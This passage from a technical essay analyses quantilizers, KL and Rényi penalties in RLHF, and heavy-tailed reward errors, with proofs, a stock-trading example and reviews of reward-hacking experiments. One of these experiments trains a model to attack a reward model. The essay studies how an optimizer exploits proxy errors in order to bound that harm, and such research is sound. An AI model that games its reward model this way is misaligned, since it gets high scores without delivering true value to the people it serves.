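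This works only if someone knows how large a single error can be. Suppose reviewers who can judge true value check a random sample of the trusted source's decisions and find no hidden cost in any of them. If the cost of one decision can't exceed 1, about 600 clean decisions are enough to establish k = 0.005 with 95% confidence. If one decision could cost 1,000, they would need about 600,000. Utilities in Gillen's setup lie between 0 and 1, which limits the error by definition. A designer worried about catastrophes has no such limit, or one so large that sampling establishes very little.

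Ceilings derived from theory, without spare data, tend to be loose. Gillen cites one that limits a digit classifier's error rate to about 16%, nearly nine times its estimated error of 1.8%. A ceiling this loose is still adequate for choosing q. In the evenly spread example the best q is √(2k), so a designer who overestimates k by a factor of nine picks 0.3 instead of 0.1. If the true k is 0.005, the 0.3-quantilizer still guarantees 0.83, against 0.90 for the best choice. Underestimating k by the same factor is more dangerous. It leads to q = 0.033, which also guarantees 0.83, but that guarantee falls to zero if the true k is six times higher than 0.005.

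### Goodhart's law

So far the proof has assumed that U never understates an action's value. In January 2016 Taylor gave a version without this assumption, which requires only that the absolute difference between U and the true value average at most k under γ. An adversary choosing the true values would never set one above U, because that would help the agent and leave less of the error bound for overstatements. The worst case therefore has only overstatements, as in the original game. Carey's paper instead limits the average signed error, which lets understatements on some actions offset unlimited overstatements on others.

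In this version, the agent can also decline to act, which has a value of zero, so it acts only if the best quantilizer has a positive guaranteed value. In the stock trader's case that value is 3.67, so the agent acts. If the proxy's average error were 3 instead of 1, the best way to act would be imitation, with a guaranteed value of 2.8 − 3 = −0.2, and the agent would do nothing.

Taylor presented this version as a response to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The levelling adversary is a clear example of the law. In the evenly spread case, its costs leave the proxy exactly right for nine tenths of ordinary behaviour, and the correlation between proxy and true value is above 0.99 across all of γ. Within the top tenth, every action has the same true value, whatever its proxy score. A developer who checked the proxy on ordinary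 behaviour would therefore find it excellent, even though it doesn't show which actions are better in the top tenth, where a maximizer would always act.

Proxies don't have to fail this way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal, and that optimizing the measure can be counterproductive when very large gaps are common enough. Taylor assumes nothing about the tail beyond the average, so the quantilizer is equally cautious whether or not the tail is dangerous. If hidden cost were unrelated to rank in the evenly spread example, a maximizer would have an expected true value of 0.995, compared with only 0.945 for the 0.1-quantilizer.

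*AISC team report: Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart*, from a 2023 project at the research programme AI Safety Camp, points out that maximizing expected utility is always optimal for a designer with well-calibrated beliefs about the true utility, so such a designer should not quantilize. The report adds that in some situations an agent is very sensitive to how someone specifies its prior beliefs. The reason to assume the worst case is therefore practical. An average error is much easier to estimate than a full probability distribution over the ways a proxy might be wrong, and a maximizer could exploit a mistake in that distribution.

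### Should a quantilizer discard the very top?

Leaving out the highest-scoring actions seems sensible if the proxy is most likely to be wrong about them. In the discussion under *Explained simply: Quantilizers*, one reader proposed sampling from the 85th to the 95th percentile instead of the 90th to the 100th. Another doubted that this would help much in practice, because they expected the lower band to contain bad actions too. AISafety.info's *Would it help to cut off the top few percent* says the idea would probably make a quantilizer safer, but proving it would take many extra assumptions about the utility function or the action distribution.

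When only the average cost is known, discarding the top-ranked actions makes the guarantee worse. The adversary's damage depends on the largest density ratio, which is 10 for any band holding a tenth of γ's probability, because the adversary can move the cost to wherever the agent samples. In the evenly spread example, the band from the 85th to the 95th percentile has an expected score of 0.90 and a largest expected cost of 0.05, so its guaranteed value is 0.85, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary 0.1-quantilizer. Always taking the 99th-percentile action gives a far worse guarantee, because the adversary can put its entire allowance on that one action.

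Discarding the top-ranked actions would be justified by evidence that, above some rank, hidden cost rises faster than the proxy score, so that true value falls as the score goes up. Suppose audits showed that the top 1% of actions have an average hidden cost of 0.3. Their average true value would be about 0.7, well below that of the actions ranked just beneath them. They would also account for 0.003 of the total average cost of 0.005, leaving at most 0.002 for everything else. An agent that discards the top 1% and samples from roughly the next 6% can then guarantee an average true value of 0.93, whereas the best quantilizer that keeps them guarantees only 0.90.

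Knowing that the proxy is less reliable at the top is weaker evidence than this. Suppose that a unit of hidden cost in the top 1% uses up only a quarter as much of the adversary's allowance as a unit elsewhere. The agent's best response is then to cap the density ratio there at a quarter of the cap elsewhere, which makes the top actions less likely but doesn't exclude them.

In some of Gillen's toy examples, the optimal policy leaves out the highest-ranked plans because their utility estimates are too noisy. Gillen's agent has a probability distribution over possible utilities for each plan, and the assumption limits how surprising the true utilities are, on average, under that distribution. Gillen converts this into a limit on the average surprise under the agent's own policy, and the adversary can divide that surprise among the agent's plans as it likes. Where the agent is very unsure of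 a plan's utility, a low true value is not very surprising, so the adversary can do a lot of damage there while using little of the allowed surprise. Gillen notes that under Taylor's limit on the average error, the optimum is always an ordinary quantilizer.

### Restricting the adversary to learnable costs

The adversary in Taylor's proof can use any cost function, including one that singles out an action for no discoverable reason. A commenter on Taylor's 2015 post objected that in general there seems to be no tractable algorithm that samples from the top fraction of γ, or that does well against such an adversary. The commenter added that training a model to play the game is no easier, because the developer has no access to the objective.

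The commenter proposed restricting the adversary to cost functions that a model can learn and compute efficiently. Developers could then train two models side by side, one that chooses actions and one that looks for a cost function on which those actions do much worse than γ. This would resemble existing forms of apprenticeship learning, in which a system learns from demonstrations. A reply in the same thread suggested a simpler method for moderate q, drawing many samples from γ and ranking them by expected utility. Finding one action in the top fraction q takes about 1/q draws, which may be feasible when that is ten or a hundred. The commenter had in mind values of q so small that the agent would have to search for good actions instead of relying on random draws.

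A weaker adversary can never do more damage to a given policy, so the restriction may allow policies with higher proxy scores, and the best of them may no longer be quantilizers. But the guarantee then covers only harms that the second model can learn to recognize, such as trades in a thinly traded stock, and not harms that depend on patterns too intricate for it to learn. Judging whether the restriction is worthwhile requires further knowledge about c, namely how much of the real hidden cost the learned cost functions can represent.

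## The KL bound from the Donsker–Varadhan formula

Developers who train language models seldom cap the density ratio. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's judgements of a language model's responses, then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model supplies the proxy utility, and the language model before this training is the base distribution γ. To stop the trained model from exploiting errors in the score, developers can subtract a multiple of KL(π‖γ) from it. Most RLHF implementations as of 2026 do this, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

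A policy with a small KL divergence can still have a huge density ratio on a few actions, so the max-divergence inequality may give these developers no useful guarantee. The Donsker–Varadhan formula gives them a different guarantee if large hidden costs are exponentially rare under γ.

### Proving the formula

For any bounded function g of the action,

$$\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma[e^{g}]=\max_{\pi}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\gamma)\Big).$$

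The proof compares π with the distribution that reweights γ in proportion to e^g:

$$\pi_g(a)=\frac{\gamma(a)\,e^{g(a)}}{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[e^{g}]}.$$

The logarithm of π/π_g is log w − g + log E_γ[e^g]. Averaging this under π gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_g)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\gamma)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[g]+\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma[e^{g}].$$

The left side is never negative. (Because the logarithm is concave, the average under π of log(π_g/π) is at most the logarithm of the average of π_g/π, which is at most log 1 = 0.) So E_π[g] − KL(π‖γ) is at most log E_γ[e^g] for every policy π. The policy π_g attains this bound, because its divergence from itself is zero. The inequality still holds when g is unbounded, but it gives no information if E_γ[e^g] is infinite.

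The formula is named after the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and S. R. S. Varadhan. *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis, 2013) describes it as a natural starting point for large deviations theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of extreme events shrink. *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Ohnishi and Honorio, 2020) points out that it also underlies most PAC-Bayes bounds on the errors of learned predictors.

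### From the formula to a cost bound

Setting g = λc, for any positive number λ, and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\gamma)+\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma[e^{\lambda c}]}{\lambda}.$$

The average inside the logarithm is the exponential moment of the cost. The bound holds for every λ, so the best λ is the one that minimizes the right side. When λ is small, the cost term is close to the ordinary average E_γ[c], but the KL term is large because the divergence is divided by λ. When λ is large, the KL term shrinks, but the exponential weights the worst costs so heavily that the cost term approaches the largest cost.

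For the stock trader's costs of 0, 1 and 15, the 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of 1.50 and an expected cost of 8. The smallest bound is 10.6, at λ ≈ 0.26. It is higher than the quantilizer's expected cost because it holds for every policy with the same KL divergence. One such policy weights the trader's actions by e^(0.26c), corners a stock 70% of the time, and has an expected cost of 10.6. The optimized bound is therefore the best possible given only the policy's KL divergence and the distribution of costs under γ.

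The average cost is enough to calculate the 1/q guarantee but not the KL bound, because two cost functions with the same average can have very different exponential moments.

### Costs with Gaussian tails

A cost is sub-Gaussian if large deviations above its average are at least as rare as they would be for a normal distribution. The exact condition, for some σ and every positive λ, is

$$\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[e^{\lambda(c-\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c])}\big]\le\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

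Substituting this into the cost bound leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\gamma)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The last two terms are smallest when they are equal, at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]+\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\gamma)}.$$

With σ = 2, a KL divergence of 2 can add at most 4 to the expected cost, and a KL divergence of 8 can add at most 8. The bound is exact when c is normal under γ with variance σ² and the policy shifts the whole distribution up by δ. The KL divergence is then δ²/(2σ²), so the bound equals δ.

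The same square root appears in estimates of how much selection inflates a noisy score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, recall that the largest of n independent scores with mean zero averages at most σ√(2 log n). For a hundred standard normal scores, the bound is 3.03, and the true average is about 2.51.

Any cost between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2, so the bound applies without any study of the cost. The resulting guarantee is weak, because once the KL divergence reaches 2, the added term is at least 1, the largest possible cost. The value σ = 1/2 is right for a cost that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, and it does not reflect how rare a disaster is under γ.

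### Rare events

Suppose γ leads to some disaster A with a small probability ε, and let c be 1 if the disaster happens and 0 otherwise. The exponential moment is then 1 − ε + εe^λ. Choosing λ = log(1/ε) makes it 2 − ε, which is less than 2, so

$$\pi(A)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\gamma)+\log 2}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

For a disaster with a base probability of one in a million and a policy with a KL divergence of log 10, the KL bound on the disaster's probability is 22%. This is close to tight, since a policy with that KL divergence can cause the disaster 20% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer with a clean cutoff has the same KL divergence, but its density ratio is at most 10, so it causes the disaster with probability at most one in 100,000. Reducing the base probability to one in a trillion only halves the KL bound, to 11%.

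KL averages log w under π, so raising the probability of a one-in-a-million event to p adds only about p × 13.8 to the KL, where 13.8 is log(1,000,000). Atar and colleagues consider the Donsker–Varadhan formula unsuitable for problems that depend on rare events, so they use Rényi divergences instead.

The convenient choice of λ makes the bound loose when the KL divergence is small. Even for π = γ, the bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million event is 5%, all of it from the log 2 term. A policy can raise the event's probability to 1% with a KL divergence of about 0.08, for which the bound is 5.6%. Lowering λ from 13.8 to 9.2 reduces the bound to the true value of 1%.

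### The belief about costs that makes a KL penalty optimal

Taylor's theorem identified quantilizers as the best policies when a designer knows only the average of a nonnegative cost. KL penalties have a theorem of the same kind, for a designer who believes something else. Let the adversary choose any cost function, positive or negative, that satisfies

$$\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma[e^{\lambda c}]\le\lambda k$$

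for a fixed λ and k. The cost bound immediately limits the expected cost to KL(π‖γ)/λ + k. The adversary can reach this limit by choosing

$$c(a)=k+\frac{\log w(a)}{\lambda}.$$

This choice is allowed, because e^(λc) is then e^(λk) times the density ratio w, and w averages 1 under γ. Its average under π is k + KL(π‖γ)/λ, since KL is the average of log w. (If π never takes some action, log w is minus infinity there, and the adversary uses a very large negative cost instead and gets as close to the limit as it likes.)

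So the value that a policy can guarantee is exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]-\frac{1}{\lambda}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\gamma)-k.$$

By the Donsker–Varadhan formula with g = λU, the policy proportional to γ·e^(λU), often called a softmax policy, maximizes this guarantee. The maximum is (1/λ) log E_γ[e^(λU)] − k. The number k lowers the guarantee without changing the choice of policy, whereas in Taylor's game k determines q.

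With λ = 0.1, the stock trader's actions and proxy scores lead to the following policy and worst-case costs.

| Action | γ | U | π | Worst-case c | U − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the index | 0.70 | 1 | 0.55 | k − 2.3 | 3.3 − k |
| Trade on news | 0.25 | 6 | 0.33 | k + 2.7 | 3.3 − k |
| Corner a stock | 0.05 | 12 | 0.12 | k + 8.7 | 3.3 − k |

The adversary makes the agent indifferent between its options. It does this partly by making the index fund better than it looks, which leaves more of its allowance for making cornering worse. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) proves the result for k = 0 and extends it to sequences of decisions. Its example is a small grid world where an agent earns 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square next to the pill, the worst-case adversary lowers the reward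 for moving to the pill and raises the rewards for moving towards the water. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* gives an earlier version, in which the adversary faces an exponential penalty for the costs it imposes instead of a limit on them.

For this game to be the right one, a designer would have to believe two consequences of the exponential condition, both derived in *Exponential Stochastic Inequality* (Grünwald, Pérez-Ortiz and Mhammedi, 2023). The average of c under γ is at most k, and the probability under γ that c exceeds k by s or more is at most e^(−λs). The first is Taylor's assumption without the restriction to nonnegative costs. The second limits the cost of rare actions much more tightly. Taylor's assumption allows a one-in-a-million action to have a hidden cost of a million times k, but under the exponential condition its cost is at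 most k + 13.8/λ.

The multiplier on a KL penalty therefore corresponds to an assumption about how bad rare responses can be. A developer who subtracts 0.1 × KL from the reward has λ = 10, and has the matching guarantee only if no response that γ produces with probability one in a million has a hidden cost above k + 1.4, in units of reward. Someone who thinks such a response could have a hidden cost of 100 needs a multiplier of about 7, which keeps the policy much closer to γ.

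The penalty matches the belief exactly only when c can take either sign. If c is never negative and k is 0, the adversary can only choose the cost function that is zero everywhere, so there is no cost for the KL penalty to guard against. For larger k, the guarantee still holds for nonnegative costs, but it may be more cautious than necessary. A developer who knows that the proxy never understates an action's value could in principle use a less cautious bound.

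RLHF can also use KL divergence in a different way that looks similar to this one. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) starts with a probability distribution over the reward of each response and lets an adversary distort it, subject to a penalty proportional to the KL divergence. This lowers the reward of responses whose reward is uncertain. The reduction depends on how uncertain the reward estimate is, not on how rare the response is under γ, so it would not correct a confident mistake about a response that γ almost never gives. The penalty on the adversary and the penalty for diverging from γ have separate multipliers, which the paper sets equal for simplicity.

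### Heavy-tailed costs

If the exponential moment is infinite for every positive λ, the cost bound is infinite too. A better proof can't make it finite for heavy-tailed costs, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Given any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, they construct another whose mean is arbitrarily high and whose KL divergence from the first is arbitrarily small.

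Their construction picks a high threshold t and a constant m. It scales up the part of the distribution above t until it has a total probability of m/t, and scales down the rest to compensate. The mean rises by at least about m, because a probability of m/t has moved to values above t. The KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{m}{t}\log\frac{1}{\gamma(c>t)}.$$

In a heavy-tailed distribution, γ(c > t) shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so log(1/γ(c > t)) grows more slowly than t, and its ratio to t goes to zero. As t increases, the KL divergence therefore goes to zero while the mean still rises by at least m, for any choice of m.

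Suppose the hidden cost exceeds t with probability 1/t² under γ for every t above 1, so that its average is 2. A policy that raises the probability of costs above a million from one in a trillion to one in ten thousand can have a KL divergence from γ of less than 0.002. Costs in that range average two million, so the policy's expected cost is about 202. The guarantee for a 0.1-quantilizer requires only a finite average, so its expected cost is at most 20 with the same hidden costs.

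Now suppose that the cost exceeds t with probability e^(−t), so its mean is 1. Raising the probability of a cost above t to 1/t then takes a KL divergence that approaches 1 as t grows, because the negative log-probability of such costs grows as fast as their size. With a KL divergence of 1, no policy can have an expected cost above 3.15. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, for a light-tailed quantity, a limit on the KL divergence limits the mean, and the shift in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does.

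The Donsker–Varadhan formula also shows that limiting KL(π‖γ) bounds the expected value of a nonnegative cost c exactly when c has a finite exponential moment under γ. One such moment is enough for a finite bound at every KL divergence. Suppose instead that c has none, and let ε > 0 be a KL budget. Applying the formula to min(c, M) and letting M grow shows that for every λ > 0 there is a policy π with λE_π[c] > KL(π‖γ) + ε. If KL(π‖γ) ≤ ε, then π is within the budget and its expected cost is more than ε/λ. Otherwise, consider the mixture that follows π with probability δ = ε/KL(π‖γ) and γ the rest of the time. Its KL divergence is at most δ·KL(π‖γ) = ε, because KL is convex, and its expected cost is at least δE_π[c], which is more than ε/λ. Since λ can be arbitrarily small, the expected cost is unbounded at every positive KL budget.

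Harm can stay limited even when the hidden cost is unlimited. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and they worry about policies that get an enormous proxy reward from the error alone. If true utility is light-tailed, these policies end up about as good as the base model, so training has achieved nothing despite the large increase in proxy reward.

The theorem applies to language models with little change. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of whole texts therefore corresponds to some way of choosing tokens, and the KL divergence between the two distributions over finished texts includes the changes at every token.

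Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the policy's true utility without limit. The KL bound on the expected cost does not require independence, but a bound on c alone does not guarantee that U − c will rise.

They also consider an agent that samples from γ conditioned on the proxy reward being above a threshold. This is a quantilizer with a clean cutoff, and raising the threshold lowers q. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the agent's true utility returns to the base average as q goes to zero. The 1/q guarantee does not rule this out, so a quantilizer is safe from heavy tails only at a moderate q.

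### Testing real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, then used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which measures a tail's heaviness from the largest values in a sample.

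OpenAssistant's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores on text generated by Llama. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The result for Llama's text matters more, since nobody uses random tokens as a base distribution.

Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring texts by altering tokens to raise Starling's score. The search found texts with higher scores, but Llama would almost never write them. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. In a heavy-tailed reward model, rare texts would have scores high enough to justify the KL divergence needed to produce them more often. The texts found scored far too low for that, although the search covered only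 a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

Kwa and colleagues note that a model with a limited input length has finitely many inputs, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. They treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range. They also caution that the policies in their theorem are only some of the high-scoring ones, and that training might never find them.

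A more serious gap between these tests and the hidden cost is that the tests use only the proxy score U, while c also depends on the true value. A heavy-tailed error can go undetected only if an equally extreme true utility cancels it in the score. Kwa and colleagues expect this to be unusual, so they regard light-tailed scores as a strong sign of light-tailed errors. But it happens when a reward model gives an ordinary score to a response that would do enormous damage, and no test of the scores will detect it.

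The same point limits the simplest remedy, capping the reward. A cap bounds the proxy from above but sets no lower bound on the true value. It can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. Clipping its rewards to a fixed range removes its incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

Optimizing a proxy can also fail with light-tailed errors if the size of the error depends on true utility. In one of their examples, true utility is a standard normal. The proxy is exactly right when utility is below −1 or above 1, and has a normal error with a variance of 4 in between. At every level of utility, the error is light-tailed and has mean zero. But the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from actions with middling utility and large positive errors, so average true utility falls back toward zero as selection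 on the proxy gets stricter. They suspect that some kind of dependence between error and utility explains why true performance fell under heavy optimization in earlier experiments, even though reward models looked light-tailed in their own tests.

### What experiments in 2026 add

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, studied best-of-n, which draws n responses from γ and keeps the one with the highest score. They prove that when the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it, the tail of the error determines how the true reward of the chosen response behaves as n grows. With normal errors, it approaches the maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off above the base average. With heavier tails, it eventually returns to the base average. They also prove that light tails alone do not guarantee an improvement, since normal errors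 can push the true reward below the base average if the errors are largest for the worst responses.

In simulations with n up to 512, the errors with the heaviest tails produced the predicted decline. Errors from a Student t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is also heavy-tailed, produced no decline in that range, although in theory they must eventually. Gui and colleagues conclude that no finite pool of responses can show that selection will stay safe beyond the size of the pool. Samples like Kwa and colleagues' 16,000 texts are therefore less reassuring. A response with a probability of one in 100,000 would be missing from a sample of that size 85% of the time.

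Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model on real responses, using 32 responses to each prompt from each of four language models. The true reward was whether an answer was correct. Tail failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. This is good evidence about mild selection on tasks with checkable answers. However, a correctness score of 0 or 1 can't register a catastrophe, and 32 responses are too few to assess one-in-a-million events.

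Zhang and colleagues tested the KL penalty itself. They agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavier by raising the size of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. They trained a language model on these rewards and scored the results with a stronger reward model not used in training. With a KL penalty, the score from the stronger model rose at first and then collapsed, while the training reward generally kept rising. With penalties based on Rényi divergences of orders 2 to 10, the score from the stronger model usually rose and levelled off.

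The transformation preserves the ranking of the responses, so it would not affect a quantilizer, which uses only the ranking. But the softmax policy that results from a KL penalty depends on the size of every score. With a KL penalty, the choice of scale for a reward model's scores therefore affects safety, even if people care only about the order.

In a second experiment, the heavy tails arose during training. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack a reward model by searching for token sequences that scored highly whether or not they made sense as text. Under a KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed a heavier upper tail, and a separate reward model's score rose and then fell. Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4 reduced both effects. This result makes the earlier tests less reassuring, because they measured the tail on random tokens and on ordinary text from a base model,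 and an optimizer may find responses that neither sample contains.

Two features of these experiments make the advantage of Rényi penalties hard to measure. Each experiment used another reward model as the judge, which may share some of the first one's errors. The experiments also used the same penalty multiplier at every order. Since a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, the same multiplier gives a stronger penalty, and some of the improvement may come from staying closer to the base model.

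Rewards can be heavy-tailed in the sense used in *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) and still satisfy the condition for the KL bound. By a heavy tail, Hsu, Lei and Chen mean that many responses score close to the maximum. Their rewards all lie between 0 and 1, so every exponential moment is finite. They estimate the tail separately for each prompt and use it to decide how cautiously to select a response. Their method weights responses almost exponentially by score when the tail is light, as a KL penalty would, and roughly in proportion to score when it is heavy, as a χ² penalty would.

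## Rényi bounds, from KL to max-divergence

To apply the 1/q guarantee, a designer needs a ceiling on the density ratio w and an estimate of the average hidden cost c. The KL bound does without the ceiling, but it requires a finite exponential moment of c. Rényi divergences give a range of bounds that use a power of the cost instead, such as its average square. For any order α above 1 and any nonnegative c,

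$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}D_\alpha(\pi\|\gamma)\Big)\Big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[c^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}\big]\Big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

Let β = α/(α−1), the power to which the bound raises the cost. β is 11 at order α = 1.1, 2 at α = 2 and 1.5 at α = 3, so a stricter limit on the policy lets us assume less about the cost. Learning theorists use Rényi divergences in the same way to bound the errors of learned predictors. Chugg, Wang and Ramdas (2023), in *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds*, cite a 2016 paper by Bégin and colleagues for this approach.

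### Proof by Hölder's inequality

The proof starts from the identity E_π[c] = E_γ[w·c]. Whenever 1/α + 1/β = 1, Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product of two nonnegative quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}_\gamma[w\cdot c]\le\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[w^\alpha]\big)^{1/\alpha}\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c^\beta]\big)^{1/\beta}.$$

The definition of the Rényi divergence gives E_γ[w^α] = exp((α−1)D_α). Raising this to the power 1/α gives the first factor of the bound. The second factor follows from 1/β = (α−1)/α.

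For the stock trader's 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected cost is 8, the bounds are as follows.

| Order α | Power β of the cost | Bound on the expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11 | 13.1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 9.60 |
| 2 | 2 | 8.31 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 8.03 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 9.15 |
| ∞ | 1 | 10 |

The middle orders give tighter bounds here than either the 1/q bound of 10 or the KL bound of 10.6. Hölder's inequality holds with equality when c is proportional to w^(α−1). For the trader, this happens at an order of about 2.68, where the bound is exactly 8. Calculating the bound at each order requires the corresponding moment of c.

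For a quantilizer with a clean cutoff, every D_α equals log(1/q), and the bound simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le\Big(\frac{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c^\beta]}{q}\Big)^{1/\beta}.$$

At order 2 the bound grows like 1/√q instead of 1/q. Whether this makes it tighter depends on how the cost is spread across actions. Take ten equally likely actions with an average cost of 1, and let q = 0.2, so the 1/q bound is 5. The order-2 bound is 2.2 if every action costs 1, and 3.2 if five actions cost 2 each and the rest cost nothing. If one action costs 10 and the rest cost nothing, the order-2 bound is 7.1, which is worse than the 1/q bound.

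Applied to an event A, with c equal to 1 when A happens and 0 otherwise, the inequality becomes

$$\pi(A)\le\big(e^{D_\alpha(\pi\|\gamma)}\,\gamma(A)\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

Suppose the base distribution leads to a disaster one time in a million, and a developer caps one divergence at log 10.

| Order of the capped divergence | Bound on the disaster's probability |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 22% |
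| 1.5 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 0.32% |
| 3 | 0.046% |
| ∞ | 0.001% |

The order-2 figure is close to the best possible, because a policy with D_2 = log 10 can cause the disaster 0.30% of the time. Moving from KL to order 2 reduces the worst-case probability of disaster about seventyfold, but it is still about three hundred times as high as for a 0.1-quantilizer.

### Proof from the Donsker–Varadhan formula

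The Donsker–Varadhan formula gives a second proof, which shows how the Rényi bound and the KL bound are related. First, it expresses the Rényi divergence in terms of KL divergences. Take the form (α−1)D_α = log E_π[w^(α−1)], and apply the formula with π as the reference distribution and (α−1) log w as the function:

$$(\alpha-1)D_\alpha(\pi\|\gamma)=\sup_R\Big((\alpha-1)\mathbb{E}_R[\log w]-\mathrm{KL}(R\|\pi)\Big).$$

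Here R ranges over distributions that never take an action π never takes. Since log(π/γ) is log(R/γ) minus log(R/π), the average of log w under R is KL(R‖γ) − KL(R‖π). Substituting this gives

$$(\alpha-1)D_\alpha(\pi\|\gamma)=\sup_R\Big((\alpha-1)\mathrm{KL}(R\|\gamma)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(R\|\pi)\Big).$$

Anantharam's *A Variational Characterization of Rényi Divergences* (2017) proves this for arbitrary pairs of distributions and credits Ofer Shayevitz with the version for finite sets. The best R is proportional to γ·w^α, so it exaggerates the policy's departures from γ. For the 0.1-quantilizer at order 2, R trades on news one time in six and corners a stock five times in six. Its KL divergence is 2.277 from γ and 0.243 from π, so D_2 is 2.277 − 2 × 0.243 ≈ 1.79, or log 6.

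Next, take any bounded function g. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality with γ as the reference and αg as the function gives, for every R,

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_R[g]\le\mathrm{KL}(R\|\gamma)+\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma[e^{\alpha g}].$$

The expression for D_α limits KL(R‖γ) to D_α + (α/(α−1))·KL(R‖π). Inserting this limit, multiplying by (α−1)/α and moving KL(R‖π) to the left leaves

$$(\alpha-1)\mathbb{E}_R[g]-\mathrm{KL}(R\|\pi)\le\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}\Big(D_\alpha(\pi\|\gamma)+\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma[e^{\alpha g}]\Big).$$

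The right side does not depend on R. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula with π as the reference, the largest value of the left side is log E_π[e^((α−1)g)]. Therefore

$$\log\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{(\alpha-1)g}]\le\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}\Big(D_\alpha(\pi\|\gamma)+\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma[e^{\alpha g}]\Big).$$

Writing the cost as c = e^((α−1)g) turns e^(αg) into c^β, and exponentiating both sides gives the Rényi bound. (For costs that are unbounded or sometimes zero, the bound follows by first truncating log c and then relaxing the truncation.)

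Dividing the last inequality by α−1 and rearranging gives one half of the variational formula of Atar and colleagues:

$$\frac1\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_\gamma[e^{\alpha g}]=\sup_\pi\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{(\alpha-1)g}]-\frac1\alpha D_\alpha(\pi\|\gamma)\Big).$$

The other half is that the policy proportional to γ·e^g attains the supremum for every Rényi order. It is also the optimal policy in the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Atar and colleagues proved their formula with Hölder's inequality, and Anantharam later derived it from the KL expression.

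Their paper defines the Rényi divergence with an extra factor of 1/α, so the last term appears there without a coefficient. Mixing the two conventions can produce a false bound. For example, using their smaller divergence in the order-2 cost bound would give an upper bound of 5.3 on the 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost, which is actually 8.

One of their examples shows how much the choice of divergence can matter for rare events. A standard Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, has a 0.0063% probability of rising above 4 within one unit of time. An upward drift of 0.1 raises this to 0.0094%. The divergence D_α between the two processes is 0.005α. The Rényi bound is smallest when α is about 44, where it is 0.0098%. A limit of 0.005 on the KL divergence alone would allow a probability of about 0.2%.

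### What happens at each end

As α grows, β falls to 1 and (α−1)/α rises to 1. The bound becomes

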